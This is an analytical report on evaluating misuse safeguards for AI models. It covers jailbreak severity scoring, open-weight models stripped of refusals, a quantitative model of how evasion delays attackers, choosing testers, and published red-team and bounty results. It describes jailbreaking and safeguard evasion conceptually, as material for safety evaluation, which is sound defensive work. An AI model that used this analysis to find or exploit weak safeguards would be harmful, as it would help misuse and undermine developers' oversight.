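| State of the jailbreak | Gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Its finder reports it in confidence** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| **Someone publishes the method** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| **Someone turns it into a tool that anyone can run** | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
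| **Freely available models can do the same** | 0 | – | – | – | 0 |

In the first three rows, the jailbreak gives access to the same capabilities, and the sum doubles only because other people can now use it without the finder's skill. In the last row, the scoring stops at the first axis because Anthropic measures gain against the tools available at the time. Its example is a model jailbroken into finding Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. Just before then, this would have been a serious finding. Today every security scanner detects the flaw, so the same behaviour would score zero.

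A jailbreak that one expert has found and kept private, with scores of 4 for gain, 4 for breadth and 0 for ease and discoverability, has a total of 8. A public jailbreak with 4 for discoverability, 2 for ease and 1 each for gain and breadth has the same total, but it is far less useful to an attacker who has it. The total is a better guide to how many people could soon cause harm than to how much harm the finder could cause.

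The scale would also need changing before anyone used it for biology. To score high on gain, a jailbreak must produce expert-level results or speed up experts considerably, and one that helps only novices scores lower. That makes sense for software, where experts are numerous and novices' attacks often fail. But Anthropic's first threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerns help for people with basic technical backgrounds, so a jailbreak that gave the help this threshold is meant to prevent might score low on gain.

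### Open-weight models

An attacker can also avoid the need for jailbreaks by using an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights so that anyone can download and run it. Classifiers, account bans and identity checks normally run on the developer's servers, so they don't come with the download. The downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but people with some technical skill can remove most of it by training the model further, and modified versions that refuse very little are publicly available.

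Such a modified model resembles a universal jailbreak that one person has found and everybody can use, except that nobody can patch it. A developer that learns of the model can't withdraw the copies or see what their users ask. The novice needs a powerful enough computer, or the money to rent one, but no jailbreaking skill.

A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. Anthropic did some of this with Claude Opus 4.6, but thinks it plausible that a sophisticated attacker with the weights could effectively undo it with further training. Anthropic's weights are not public, so an attacker would first have to steal them. In 2025 the company judged that this would be very challenging for "the vast majority of attackers", and in February 2026 for "the majority of attackers".

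Open-weight models change how much help a guarded model adds. In the first section's example, an unrestricted model raises each of 900 novices' chance of success by 1 percentage point. If an open-weight model without safeguards already raises it by 0.4 points, the novices would achieve 3.6 extra successes on average whatever the guarded model's developer did. If the guarded model's safeguards let 2% of the novices through to the stronger model, those 18 would add 0.11, for a total of 3.71. Without those safeguards, the total would be 9. The safeguards would therefore remove about 59% of the novices' added risk, compared with 98% if there were no open alternative.

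How serious a jailbreak looks therefore depends on the baseline. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report compared harm with a world in which attackers had only the tools of 2023. The draft severity scale uses whatever is available now. A moving baseline, unlike a fixed one, makes a model look safer when others catch up with it. Every developer can then truthfully say that its own model adds little, while the risk from all the models together keeps growing. Anthropic reports both the risk its models add to that from other companies' models and the risk there would be if every developer behaved as it does. In February 2026 it considered both very low but not negligible for known biological and chemical weapons.

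The Amazon researchers' method is an example of the moving baseline. When Anthropic repeated the test on weaker models, several of them, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2 family, found the same software flaws as Fable 5. The bypass had therefore given its users nothing they could not get elsewhere. This is weak evidence about biology, where the gap between guarded and open models may be wider or narrower than it is for finding simple flaws in code.

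The size of that gap also determines whether a shared jailbreak is worth using. Suppose a guarded model would score 60 on some measure of useful help if it were unrestricted, and the best open-weight model scores 45. A jailbreak that reduces the guarded model's performance by a third brings it down to about 40, so the attacker would do better with the open model and would run less risk of detection. A jailbreak that reduces performance by 7.7% leaves the guarded model at about 55, which is better than the open model. With these figures, the attacker breaks even at a loss of 25%. If jailbreaks reduce the performance of stronger models less, as Zhu and colleagues' results suggest, then shared jailbreaks help novices most on the models that most outperform open alternatives.

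## A quantitative model of evasion cost and uplift

Real safeguards mostly delay attackers, although most of the invented examples so far treat an attacker as either stopped or let through. Someone with two months to spare can lose two weeks and still succeed. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for turning this delay into an estimate of risk. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Three of the six researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the method as one way to justify releasing a model, but not the only way.

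### The attacker and the formula

Clymer and colleagues assume the attacker is a novice, or "lone wolf", with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. They don't specify how good the novice is at jailbreaking. They count only efforts of more than two weeks as attempts.

Their uplift model needs seven inputs.

| Symbol | Meaning | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
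| **a** | Attempts per year | Specialists in the threat |
| **D** | Average damage from a successful attempt | The same specialists |
| **f(t)** | How attackers differ in the time t they will invest | The same specialists |
| **p_none(t)** | Chance of success after time t if the developer does not release the AI model | The same specialists |
| **p_pre(t)** | Chance of success after time t with an unrestricted model | The same specialists, using tests of the AI model |
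| **Q** | Harmful requests a novice makes per day with an unrestricted model | The same specialists, using tests of the AI model |
| **E(r)** | Evasion cost: total time spent getting r requests past safeguards | Testers who attack the safeguards |

The risk in any scenario is

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where p(t) is the success curve for that scenario. The integral is an average. It takes the chance of success for each length of time an attacker might invest and weights it by the share of attackers who would invest that much.

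In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti (2025), a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, estimated how long lone attackers would persist with a biological weapon. He looked at past terrorist plots and a survey of forecasters, and checked the result against how long people keep up diets and gym memberships. He estimated that about 32% of those who put in one month would go on to three, 16% to six and 8% to twelve. Forecasters in the same survey also estimated the chance that someone with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering would make an influenza virus in a working laboratory without AI. Their median estimate was 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve.

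| Time the attacker will invest | Share of attackers | Chance of success | Share × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 to 3 months** | 68% | taken as 0 | 0 |
| **3 to 6 months** | 16% | 0.8% | 0.13% |
| **6 to 12 months** | 8% | 3.5% | 0.28% |
| **12 months or more** | 8% | 7% | 0.56% |
| **All** | 100% | | 0.97% |

The last column adds up to about 1%, which is also Righetti's overall estimate for this group. Roughly 87% of that total comes from the 16% of attackers who persist for six months or more.

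Uplift is the difference between two such risks, one with the safeguarded AI model on the market and one without it:

uplift = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt − a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

Here p_post is the success curve with safeguards in place. The published paper has p_pre in the second integral, which must be a slip, since by the paper's definitions it should be p_none. With p_pre, the formula would compare a safeguarded model with an unrestricted one, and because safeguards never help an attacker, the uplift could never be positive.

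### How evasion cost enters

The remaining step gives p_post:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker who needs r answers spends r/Q days on the project with an unrestricted model. With safeguards he spends E(r) more days but gets the same answers, so his chance of success is the same. Safeguards therefore stretch the curve of success against time to the right without lowering its maximum. A novice with unlimited time would do as well as with an unrestricted model.

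To measure E(r), specialists write a list of harmful requests that covers the route to the weapon, and testers try to get them answered. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as an unrestricted model gives. Each tester's results form a curve of requests answered against time spent. Clymer and colleagues want these testers to be better at evasion than the average novice, so that the estimate errs toward overstating risk. The developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds the time needed to get a new account, which a separate team measures. Real bans would waste testers' time and make the results erratic.

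Published tests come close to this but don't quite match it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* asked red teamers to report how long they spent developing each jailbreak, but counted an answer as a success if it earned at least half of the unrestricted model's score. Putting such results straight into the formula would treat a half-useful answer as a fully useful one and overstate the risk. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, the research organisation FAR.AI measured the cost of finding a universal jailbreak in dollars instead of days, and where its search found none, calculated a statistical lower limit on the cost. Both time and money matter for a novice with up to $30,000, because he could pay for computer time to do some of the searching.

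### Sixty days to spend

In a hypothetical example, every attacker has 60 days and can make three requests a day to an unrestricted model, for a total of 180 answers. If a novice needs an extra half day per request to get past a restricted model's safeguards, each request takes him five-sixths of a day instead of a third. In 60 days he gets 72 answers, which an unrestricted model would have given him in 24 days.

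An attacker with a universal jailbreak spends time on evasion once instead of on every request. If somebody has shared the jailbreak and a novice needs a day to find it, he has 59 of his 60 days left. An expert red teamer who needs two days to discover it has 58 left.

To convert days into risk, suppose that an unrestricted model gives a 1% chance of success after 60 days and that the chance rises with the square of the time. Righetti's survey gives some support for a curve that steep early on, since doubling the time from three months to six raised the chance more than fourfold. Suppose also that there are ten attempts a year, each success kills 1,000 people, and the chance of success without the model is 0.1%.

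| Attacker | Requests answered | Days of unrestricted help | Chance of success | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI model not released** | – | – | 0.10% | 10 |
| **Unrestricted model** | 180 | 60 | 1.00% | 100 |
| **Novice, half a day per request** | 72 | 24 | 0.16% | 16 |
| **Expert, two days for a universal jailbreak** | 174 | 58 | 0.93% | 93 |
| **Novice, one day to find a shared one** | 177 | 59 | 0.97% | 97 |

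The uplift is 6 deaths a year when novices work alone and 87 when they have the shared jailbreak. A developer who measured evasion cost only with unaided novices would underestimate the second figure about fourteenfold. The expert's curve gives 83 and closely approximates what novices face once a jailbreak is shared, because finding the jailbreak takes nearly all of the skill but very little of the 60 days.

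This works only while the shared jailbreak keeps working and its answers stay as good as the unrestricted model's. Clymer and colleagues include the second condition in their definition of a universal jailbreak. Many real jailbreaks make the answers worse, so 59 days is an upper limit.

The average evasion cost can also understate the risk. Suppose half of the novices lose a tenth of a day per request and the other half lose nine-tenths. The average is still half a day, but the first group gets about 46 days' worth of help and the second about 16. Their chances of success are 0.59% and 0.07%, which average 0.33%, about twice the 0.16% in the table. Clymer and colleagues avoid this by modelling E(r) as a probability distribution. Novices who find evasion easy contribute most of the risk even if they are only part of the group, so a few testers with unusually low evasion costs deserve more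 attention than the average.

### What happens when a universal jailbreak comes out

The formula describes a steady state. Clymer and colleagues also simulated a sudden change. In the simulation, novices start attempts at random times and the safeguards work until someone releases a universal jailbreak that the developer can't block. From then on, everyone effectively has an unrestricted model.

Risk rises gradually to its new level after the release, because only people who start after it get the full benefit. Those already working on an attack have made slow progress until then. In the invented case, a novice who is halfway through his 60 days has had 36 answers, worth 12 days. If he spends one day finding the jailbreak and uses the other 29 fully, he finishes with 41 days' worth and a 0.47% chance of success, roughly midway between the old 0.16% and the new 0.97%.

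In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, risk crossed the developer's threshold three months after release. They assume that the developer can respond within one month, if necessary by restricting access to the AI model, and conclude that this is soon enough. Both periods are illustrative. They chose example parameters for what they call a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and the month is an arbitrary stand-in for however long a developer expects to need.

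The three-month interval depends on the developer's risk limit and on how fast attackers work. In the invented case, if the limit was 50 expected deaths a year in total, the risk would cross it about 32 days after the release. If the limit was 25, it would take 12 days, and a response that took a month would come too late. The interval would also shrink if attackers worked faster, so a better AI model gives its developer less time to react.

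The month starts when the developer identifies the problem, and a jailbreak that a few people share privately might not show up in any test. Anthropic's lapse with its contractors' conversations lasted eleven months. Clymer and colleagues ask developers to keep testing after release and to let testers look for jailbreaks on the internet and buy them on black markets, which would shorten the delay in finding any that are for sale.

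### Where the assumptions could fail

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the formula, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative", meaning that a developer can choose inputs that push the estimate upwards. This works for some of the assumptions but may not work for all of them.

The restriction to novices comes from the safety case, not the list, where the developer must first show that the AI model can raise risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one particular route. The suggested evidence for this is expert judgement, but the planning trials with trained people make the claim hard to support for the best current models. Modelling a specialist's attack would require a separate success curve, evasion cost and distribution of time. The mathematics allows a developer to repeat the calculation for each group and add up the results, but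 pessimistic assumptions about novices can't make up for leaving out specialists.

Nearly as much depends on the assumption that an AI model affects risk only through time. In the formula, a, D and f(t) are the same whether or not the developer releases the model. But a model could change all three by drawing in people who would otherwise never have tried, keeping attackers going when they would have given up, or pointing them to a more harmful weapon. Safeguards might also deter attackers as well as take up their time. An attacker who fears that the company will report him to the police may stop after one blocked request, even if he has weeks left. The formula treats a ban only as a delay and leaves out deterrence, so in this respect it overstates the risk.

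Clymer and colleagues also assume a fixed number of attempts per year, spread evenly. But terrorism tends to come in waves. According to Righetti, jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s. News of a working jailbreak could itself start a wave. The assumption that attempts are independent has little effect on an estimate of average risk, because expected successes add up whether or not the attempts are related. It matters more for estimating the chance of several attacks in the same year.

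Assuming that novices would make the same requests in the same order, however long evasion takes, probably understates the risk. Someone who loses half a day on every question would stop asking the easy ones. If 30 of the 180 questions matter most and he can find the other answers elsewhere, he loses 15 days to evasion instead of 36. The formula can also give a negative uplift. If the chance of success without the AI model were 0.2% in the invented case, the novice who struggled with safeguards for 60 days would have a 0.16% chance, which is lower than if he had never used the model. A real attacker would give up on it. A developer can correct this by using whichever of p_post and p_none is higher at each point, although that still ignores the attacker who uses the AI model for some questions and other sources for the rest.

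The last doubtful assumption is that a novice makes a fixed number of requests per day and gains nothing from more. The invented case uses three requests a day, following an example from Clymer and colleagues in which experts judge that novices would not benefit from a fourth. This assumption makes quick patching look very effective, because a jailbreak that lasts one day yields only three answers. But someone who already knew all 180 questions could ask them that day. A novice probably doesn't know them, since many will be about things that go wrong later. A trained person could list far more of them in advance, which is another reason a calculation for novices doesn't apply to specialists.

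### Threats that need only a few answers

The remaining assumption is that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks. This fits biological weapons, which take a long time to make and require help along the way. Safeguards that add half a day to each request can then slow the attacker many times, and the developer has time to notice and respond.

Suppose instead that an attack needs only five answers. The same safeguards then use up two and a half of the attacker's 60 days, about 4%, and the attack may be over before anyone patches the jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the safety case is hard to justify where a few requests can do great damage, and they leave threats that develop within days as an open problem.

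Some cyber attacks are of this kind, and because hackers can work so quickly, neither a slow success curve nor a one-month response fits them. Cyber attacks also take many forms, so it is hard to write a list of requests that represents them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing with a task that is unusually easy or unusually close to legitimate work, reasoning that users who can't jailbreak an AI model for that task can't do so for harder ones. This deals with the variety of attacks but not their speed.

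Even for biology, the formula assumes that an attacker needs steady help. If he could get a whole plan in one session, which Anthropic admits is possible, the relevant evasion cost would be the time it takes to get the first good answer or two, and the curve for 180 requests would be of little use to a developer.

### Models with attackers of different skill

Righetti's model, also from 2025, does vary the attacker's training. It covers individuals and groups of up to five who might cause an epidemic, and divides potential attackers into people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and everyone else with enough money. For each category, he multiplied the number of people by the chance that they could make the virus in a laboratory, the chance that they could overcome the practical obstacles outside one, and the rate at which they would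 try. He then compared today's risk with the risk in a scenario where a trial shows an AI model enabling an extra 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus within three months, and the AI model also helps with planning.

The table gives his central estimates. The last column is a calculation from them, using his success rates for the practical obstacles, 67% for the PhDs and 33% for the others. (His summary table labels these as the share who would be caught, but the arithmetic uses them as the share who get through.)

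| Group | People | Could make the virus, now → with AI | Would try, per million per year, now → with AI | Share of attacks, now → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biology PhDs** | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 70% → 18% |
| **Science and engineering graduates** | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 23% → 63% |
| **Others** | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 8% → 19% |

On these numbers, PhDs are the smallest group but account for 70% of today's risk. In the AI scenario their share falls to less than a fifth, and they account for only about a tenth of the increase. That supports Clymer and colleagues' focus on novices, because uplift is the increase. But Righetti defined the scenario by its effect on graduates and simply assumed that the PhDs' success rate would double. If an AI model doubled everyone's success rate and changed nothing else, 70% of the increase would come from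 PhDs, and a calculation limited to novices would miss most of it. Novices dominate the increase only if the AI model helps them proportionally far more than it helps specialists, and the laboratory trial with novices in Boston found no sign of an effect as large as the one in Righetti's scenario.

The other columns show what a fixed number of attempts leaves out. Graduates become eleven times as likely to be able to make the virus and twice as likely to try, so the attacks expected from them rise 22-fold. A model with a fixed number of attempts would show only an 11-fold rise. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when Righetti raised only the graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raised only their willingness to try, to one in a million. They passed 100,000 when he raised both. In another scenario, where AI also helps to identify more dangerous viruses,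 expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year although the number of capable people does not rise. Clymer and colleagues' formula could represent that increase only if D could change.

These figures are largely guesses. Righetti's 90% range for annual deaths in the first AI scenario runs from about 1,000 to 305,000. Six specialists and five experienced forecasters reviewed the model. The specialists' median estimate was an increase from 5,000 to 7,000 deaths a year, while Righetti estimated an increase from 2,000 to 14,000. The reviewers had read his reasoning first, so any agreement with him is weaker evidence. His model estimates risk before any mitigation. To show how much of the increase safeguards could prevent, it would need an evasion cost for each group, of the kind that Clymer and colleagues measure for novices.

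Attackers' skill varies more widely in cyber security. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine different attacks, with attackers ranging from amateurs to states. They estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. AI did not consistently help low-skilled attackers more than high-skilled ones, or the reverse, and no single factor explained most of the increase in risk. Both findings count against a model in which only novices matter and only time changes, at least for hacking. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and many of the estimates came from language models standing in for experts.

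The experts in that project disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success. In Clymer and colleagues' formula, a and D multiply everything, so a tenfold error in either produces a tenfold error in the estimated uplift. Expert judgement is harder to check in biology than in cyber security, because cyber specialists can compare theirs with decades of recorded incidents, while biosecurity specialists have to reason about attacks that have never happened (*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026).

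Testing with skilled people can give a fairly good value for E(r), the only input that testers can measure directly. When a developer compares two sets of safeguards on the same AI model, errors in a and D cancel because both risks are multiplied by the same a and D. In the invented case, the ratio of 97 expected deaths to 16 would be the same with a hundred attempts a year as with ten. The formula is therefore more reliable for choosing between safeguards than for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

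## Whom to test with: novices, domain experts or expert red teamers

The measured difficulty of evading safeguards depends on who tests them. A student, a virologist and a professional jailbreaker would each take a different amount of time to get the same requests past the same safeguards. Developers can't test with real attackers, so they have to choose testers to act as proxies.

What a test result shows depends on the tester. If a professional jailbreaker fails after hundreds of hours, a novice working alone would almost certainly fail too, but the professional's success is little evidence that a novice could succeed. A novice's success proves that the safeguards are weak, though they may still be weak if a few novices fail.

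| Proxy | What it measures | Which way it errs | When it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Untrained novices** | What ordinary people get from the model unaided | Understates risk if the panel is small or jailbreaks spread | Attackers work alone |
| **Domain experts** | How accurate and dangerous the answers are | Overstates what a novice could do with them, understates how easily safeguards fail | Grading answers, or standing in for trained attackers |
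| **Expert red teamers** | How long a skilled person needs to get past the safeguards | Overstates the risk from novices who work alone | Jailbreaks spread, or attackers can pay for skill |
| **Open bounty programme** | What a large crowd can find for money | Misses people who keep or sell what they find | The worry is what the public could discover |
| **Relay: experts supply the jailbreak, novices use it** | What a shared jailbreak is worth to a novice | Either way, depending on the jailbreak | Jailbreaks spread but make the answers worse |

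### The average novice and the best of many

Novices are good testers for measuring what novices can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes a trial that had to use non-experts, because it tested whether they could write feasible protocols for a virology procedure. The odds of writing one were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading models as for a group that had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9).

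Safeguards are different because one person can find a jailbreak that everyone else can use. Suppose a novice would need 2,000 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, and luck alone decides when he finds it. A developer that paid ten novices to try for 40 hours each would have an 82% chance of seeing no success, and would probably conclude that novices can't do it. If 1,000 people then spent 40 hours each on the released model, they would find about 20 jailbreaks. Real searchers would find fewer because they repeat each other's mistakes. But once people share jailbreaks, the fastest searcher matters more than the average one, and a panel of ten is unlikely to include him.

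Anthropic's public challenge of 2025 gives an idea of how unlikely a small panel is to include a highly skilled jailbreaker. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got past them on all eight. A random ten of the 339 would have had an 11% chance of including any of the four, and a random 100 would have had a 75% chance. All 339 had volunteered and had already succeeded once, so a panel of ordinary people would presumably have been less likely to include anyone that skilled.

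Clymer and colleagues point out that many more people can look for jailbreaks after a model's release, and that some who mean no harm may share what they find. The people who matter here are therefore all those who enjoy breaking chatbots, surely a much larger group than would-be attackers.

Novices are still the best testers for finding out how much help a model gives without a jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute found that some models answered some malicious requests directly. Ordinary users would come across these failures by accident, but an expert paid for clever attacks might not look for them.

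### Testers who know the right answer

Developers need domain experts mainly to judge answers. In the bacterial weapons study by Ackerman and colleagues, 15 specialists in microbiology, biodefence and covert operations each rated roughly 200 to 400 answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty and danger.

The specialists also estimated how likely an ordinary user would be to accept each answer instead of asking again. These estimates may be wrong because experts find it hard to imagine missing an error, while the errors that ruin an experiment look right to a novice. Other errors are obvious to anyone. In a few answers, which the researchers threw out, the model confused the bacterium *Brucella* with Brussels sprouts.

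Using domain experts as stand-ins for attackers biases a test in two opposite directions. Most have no special skill at jailbreaking, so they may fail where a skilled attacker would succeed, which makes the safeguards look stronger than they are. But when they do get an answer, they use it far better than a novice could, which makes the model look more dangerous than it would be in a novice's hands. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. In its comments on draft American guidance, the digital-rights organisation CDT (2024) suggested including domain experts in red teams and teaching the testers the common ways past safeguards, which would be a partial remedy. RAND had done something similar in its 2023 exercise, and its mixed teams still had trouble getting useful answers.

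A tester who knows the correct answer has a much easier task than a novice, even if both have the same jailbreak. If a jailbroken model answers a question correctly on 40% of tries and each try takes an hour, a tester who recognises wrong answers at once needs two and a half hours on average. The novice also gets an average of one and a half wrong answers before the right one, but if he discovers each mistake only when an experiment fails a week later, the question takes him an extra ten and a half days. A developer that assumed the novice would need only two and a half hours would greatly overstate the risk.

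Clymer and colleagues describe three grading methods that handle this problem differently. In all three, the tester may ask the model anything, then picks out the useful parts of its replies and submits them for grading.

| Does the tester know the answer? | What a wrong submission costs | How realistic it is |
|---|---|---|
| **No** | A heavy penalty | Closest to a real novice |
| **No** | Nothing, but only one submission every five minutes | Easier than real life, since the score tells the tester when to stop |
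| **Yes** | Nothing, with the same limit | Easiest, since the tester can also see where the model went wrong |

The penalty represents the time a novice loses by acting on a wrong answer. This arrangement is the most realistic but hard to keep up, because people who test a model for months see the same questions again and already know the answers. If the developer replaces dangerous questions with harmless ones, testers may be able to find the answers on the internet. Telling all testers the answers from the start removes the problem, but they might then give the model an answer and get it to repeat it, which the developer has to detect and forbid.

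For their safety case, Clymer and colleagues chose testers who do not know the answers and face no penalty for mistakes, as Anthropic had done in a bounty. The limit of one submission every five minutes prevents blind guessing but still allows 96 submissions in an eight-hour day, far more feedback than a real attacker gets.

The order of the requests matters too. Clymer and colleagues let testers start with whichever requests seem easiest, although a novice needs answers in the order that the work demands. Assigning requests at random would give testers less of an advantage, but it might be harder than a novice's real order and so make the safeguards look too strong. Clymer and colleagues also suggest sorting requests by project stage and starting different testers at different stages, or scoring testers by their worst stage. That score would suit a project with a bottleneck, because a tester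 who got every easy answer but missed the hard one would get little credit.

### Hiring, paying and equipping red teamers

Clymer and colleagues propose testing with both contractors and entrants in a public bounty. The developer would hire contractors with proven skill at evading safeguards, so that novices are unlikely to do better. The bounty would add variety, because people who learned jailbreaking in the same place tend to try the same things.

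Contractors would earn a flat wage plus a bonus for getting requests answered, while bounty entrants would earn money only if they succeed. The pay should also reward testers for avoiding account bans, because a real attacker loses time when his account is banned. No tester should hold shares in the developer or otherwise profit from the model's release, since a shareholder gains when the safeguards seem to work.

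To keep contractors from getting bored, the developer would drop those who do much worse than the rest. This seems risky because successes against strong safeguards are so rare that a good tester could go months without one. If the developer dropped that tester, it would lose some of the variety it wanted.

Testers should have at least the resources of a novice with $30,000. The resources Clymer and colleagues list are the internet, other AI models, research papers, social media, hired online workers and black markets. Testers should also know as much about the safeguards as the public will know after release. Testers may copy or buy a jailbreak, so their evasion cost reflects the cheapest way of getting one.

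The developer must not train the safeguards on the testers' attempts, except through the same patching it would apply to jailbreaks found after release. Otherwise the safeguards would fit these particular testers and look stronger than they are. Patching also has to be faster in the test, because a tester with a universal jailbreak could get the whole list of requests answered in one afternoon, while a novice might benefit from only three answers a day. Clymer and colleagues would therefore patch after every three answers or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

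Much of this advice comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025), which sets out five steps:

1. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, and ideally which attackers it has in mind.
2. It lists the safeguards.
3. It collects evidence that they work, using outsiders either to gather the evidence or to check it.
4. It plans regular reassessment.
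5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and preferably shares its reasons with outsiders.

Specifying the attacker before testing is useful because the developer then cannot dismiss a successful tester as unrealistic, at least if the tester had no more skill and money than that attacker.

In the second step, the institute distinguishes safeguards within the system, such as classifiers, from those that keep people out of it and those that maintain the other safeguards over time. These need different testers, because someone skilled at jailbreaking may not know how to open an account under a false name. Clymer and colleagues therefore measure bans with a separate team and add expert estimates for the illegal methods that testers cannot try.

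Each of these choices errs on the side of caution, and the errors multiply. Suppose the developer uses highly skilled testers, lets them choose the order, tells them their scores, does not penalize mistakes and buys jailbreaks for them. If each choice doubled the estimated risk, the estimate would be 32 times too high. A true risk of two expected deaths a year would appear as 64, which is over the limit of 50 in the earlier example, and the developer would restrict the model unnecessarily. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations this conservative risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies needlessly. Companies may also learn to ignore the results.

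### What testers have found

The UK AI Security Institute has published the most useful series of figures, because its own experts tested successive systems. It compared how two leading systems, released six months apart, handled requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the earlier system, but more than seven hours to bypass the later one, which required a new universal jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies, a researcher at the institute, gives five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

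The ten minutes were spent applying a public jailbreak, and the seven hours inventing a new one. A novice could apply a public jailbreak, perhaps in an hour or two, but the institute expects that he would take far longer than its experts to invent one. The roughly 40-fold increase therefore understates how much the later system's improved safeguards hinder a novice working alone, who could no longer copy a jailbreak. If an expert shares the new jailbreak, the improvement hardly changes the novice's position.

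Nobody has measured how much longer a novice would take to find a jailbreak, although the risk depends heavily on it. The table uses the hypothetical attacker from the previous section, who has 60 days and would have a 1% chance of success with an unrestricted model. It assumes that he searches for eight hours a day, finds a universal jailbreak and loses no more time after that.

| Novice's search time compared with the expert's | Hours of searching | Days left | Chance of success |
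|---|---|---|---|
| **The same** | 7 | 59 | 0.97% |
| **5 times as long** | 35 | 56 | 0.86% |
| **20 times as long** | 140 | 43 | 0.50% |
| **50 times as long** | 350 | 16 | 0.07% |

The expert's seven hours are compatible with every row. In the last row, the novice has a better chance without the model, 0.1%, than with it.

By December 2025 the institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, and the jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a model without safeguards. It cautioned that a model's compliance in the comparison of the two systems might not indicate risk, because the measure did not capture whether the answers were correct or whether a novice could use them. Progress on safeguards was also uneven, as some recent systems could be bypassed with basic, widely available jailbreaks, and safeguards outside biology were usually much weaker.

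The institute also compared models' general ability with their resistance to attack in a public competition and found almost no relation, with ability accounting for about a tenth of the variation (R² = 0.097). It attributes the differences between models mainly to how much effort developers put into defence. A good result for one model is therefore poor evidence about its successor, so the developer has to test again.

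Hours from different testing programmes are hard to compare. Each success in Anthropic's 2025 challenge took at least 33 hours, and later testers spent 1,700 hours without one, but the systems, questions and definitions of success differed. In the *AI Security Leaderboard*, attempts that experts assembled produced roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random ones on two models, and neither kind produced any on the other two.

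### Whom developers use now

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with internal and external jailbreak testers, jailbreaks from earlier testing, and its latest automated attackers. It also tried difficult requests from human red teamers and from real use of its products. The requests from real use come closest to novice testing, since most of the people who wrote them were presumably ordinary users. But those people were using earlier models, so their requests don't show how they would respond to Astra's refusals.

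OpenAI reports that in its cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. If attempts were independent, an attacker with ten tries would have a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once, compared with more than 99% for Sol's. These estimates leave out classifiers and bans, which would stop some attempts.

According to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026), OpenAI also ran a bounty on an earlier model, GPT-5.5, offering $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got it to answer five biology safety questions. Applicants needed experience in AI red teaming, security or biosecurity, so the programme was open to both expert red teamers and domain experts but excluded talented amateurs with no record. Testing ran from 28 April to 27 July and covered the model only in OpenAI's desktop coding application.

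The rules required a single prompt that worked on all five questions in a fresh conversation without setting off moderation. An attacker could just as well use five prompts, so if nobody wins such a contest, that is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The prize is also less than the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allow their novice, who could in principle offer more for a jailbreak. He could not match Anthropic's top payment of $45,000.

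For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reports internal and external red-teaming of the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also has a bounty for jailbreaks, but its results are hard to interpret as a test, because few reports could mean either that few jailbreaks exist or that the people who found them didn't report them.

In the uplift trials and planning exercises described earlier, Anthropic mostly tested novices and biologists using unrestricted models. These tests measured what people do with a model's answers. Anthropic used different testers to measure how hard the answers are to get. Its 2025 trial, in which novices used an expert's jailbreak, is a rare case of measuring both together.

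### Arguments for novices and for experts

The thresholds are a reason to test with novices. Anthropic's first threshold and OpenAI's High level both concern people with basic technical training, so a test with professionals measures a different group. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025) argues that red teaming should concentrate on what real attackers might do and cover the whole system, including the detection and banning of malicious users. Real novices give up, misread refusals and believe wrong answers. These failures lower the risk in practice, and a test with experts doesn't capture them.

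Supporters of expert testing can reply that a novice trial goes out of date as soon as somebody publishes a new jailbreak. The participants also have different motives from attackers, as the hourly staff did in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Bonuses help, but a developer can hardly pay novices enough to make them as obsessed as an attacker.

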